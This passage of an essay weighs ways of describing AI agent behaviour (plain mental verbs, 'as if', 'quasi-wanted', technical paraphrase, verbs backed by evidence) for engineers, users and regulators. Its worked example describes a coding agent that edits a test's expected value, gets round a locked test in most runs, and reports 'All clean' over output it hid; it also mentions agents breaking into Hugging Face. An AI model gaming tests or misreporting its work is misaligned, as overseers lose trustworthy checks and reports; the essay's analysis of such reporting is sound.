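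### What technical wording costs

People have had a long time to get good at talking about minds. In *Don't anthropomorphize computers, they hate that*, Wheeler (2013) notes that a seven-year-old can follow a sentence about Sally saying that Linda likes Tom, although Tom won't talk to Linda. He thinks this skill is a main reason people use mental words for computers. Few readers have had nearly as much practice with tool calls and reward functions.

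A technical warning can also lead to the wrong precaution. Suppose a company tells its customers that "in some sessions, outputs included modifications to test files". A careful customer will lock the test files. If the company had written that the agent looks for ways to make tests pass, the same customer would also have checked whether the agent could tell the test runner to skip one. The company could list every trick it has seen in technical terms, but the list would be long, busy customers might not finish it, and it would leave out any trick the agent hasn't used yet. (If the agent only has a habit of editing test files, the technical warning is the better one, and the other sends customers looking for tricks that never happen.)

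Wording that plays down what AI systems do can also be false. A commenter on Hullman's seminar essay proposed describing chatbot output as randomly generated text that nothing has checked against reality or logic. That description is wrong for a coding agent, which runs tests, reads the error message and tries again. Someone who believed it would have seen little reason to worry about the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face.

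The substitutes for "hallucination", the usual word for a false statement by a language model, have a similar problem. Critics object that "hallucination" implies the system perceives things and has lost touch with reality. Freire and colleagues list several replacements, including "mirage", which puts the illusion in the user's mind, "confabulation", which comes from the study of human memory, and "bullshit", which implies indifference to the truth. None of them fits the agent that reported "All clean" after its own command had hidden most of the code checker's output. "It reported on output it hadn't fully seen" is clearer, and the developer can see from it what to fix.

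### One sentence in five versions

Suppose the programmer has now repeated the invoice task ten times with the test file locked. In seven runs the agent got round the test some other way, and in three it reported that the test still failed. She could describe its behaviour in any of these ways:

- **Plain mental verb:** The agent wanted the test to pass, so it changed the expected total.
- **"As if":** The agent acted as if it wanted the test to pass, and changed the expected total.
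- **Quasi-desire:** The agent quasi-wanted the test to pass, so it changed the expected total.
- **Technical paraphrase:** Given the request, the error message and the test file, the model produced a tool call replacing 100 with 90 in the test file, the harness carried it out, and the test command then ended without an error.
- **Mental verb with evidence:** The agent wanted the test to pass. It changed the expected total, and when the test file was locked, it got round the test another way in seven runs out of ten.

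An engineer who reads the plain version, with the word "wanted", immediately has something to try, such as locking the file. But she can't tell whether the writer has already tried it, or whether "wanted" is a guess from a single edit. A user learns to be suspicious when the agent reports a pass, but he may also conclude that the agent is dishonest and will hide what it does. A regulator has the most reason to object, because "wanted" in an official report looks like a court's finding about a defendant's intent, and the company that rewarded the model for passing tests isn't mentioned.

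Adding "as if", or putting "wanted" in quotation marks, shows that the writer isn't claiming to know what is inside the agent. It doesn't change what an engineer would predict or give the engineer more evidence. Quotation marks are also ambiguous, since the writer may mean that the agent has no desires, that it has no feelings, or only that the word is informal. A user could easily take them to mean that the problem isn't serious. The danger for a regulator is that a company can warn that its agent acts "as if" it wants something and later deny having said anything definite.

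"Quasi-wanted" is defined to mean only that the behaviour can be interpreted as wanting, whereas putting "wanted" in quotation marks has no set definition. Engineers who know the definition can use the term without arguing about real desires. Most users don't know it, and many will probably take "quasi" to mean "half-heartedly", which is wrong for an agent that keeps trying different methods. A regulator could write the definition into a rule, as laws do with other technical terms. But more than one interpretation may fit the same behaviour, so the regulator and the company could each find an expert to defend the one that suits them.

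The technical paraphrase is about three times as long as the plain version. An engineer can check every part of it against the log and see where to block the edit, but it gives her no reason to expect a different trick next time. It is nearly useless to an ordinary user, who wants to know whether the invoice is right. It gives a regulator facts that don't depend on any theory of desire, but a company could file this entirely accurate report without admitting that the function is still broken. Like the plain version, it also omits the training, so a regulator who wants to know who was responsible would have to ask for a separate statement, such as "the company rewarded the model whenever the tests passed".

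A mental verb backed by evidence works best for all three readers. The engineer gets a hypothesis and the trials that support it, and can run more. The user learns that locking the test file isn't enough. The regulator can ask for the records of the ten runs, and can reject the word "wanted" and still use the rest of the report. The main risk is that the writer will report only the behaviour that fits her verb, so she should also include the three runs in which the agent reported the failure. On the day of an incident, before she has run these trials, she should report what the agent did and add a motive later if the trials support one.
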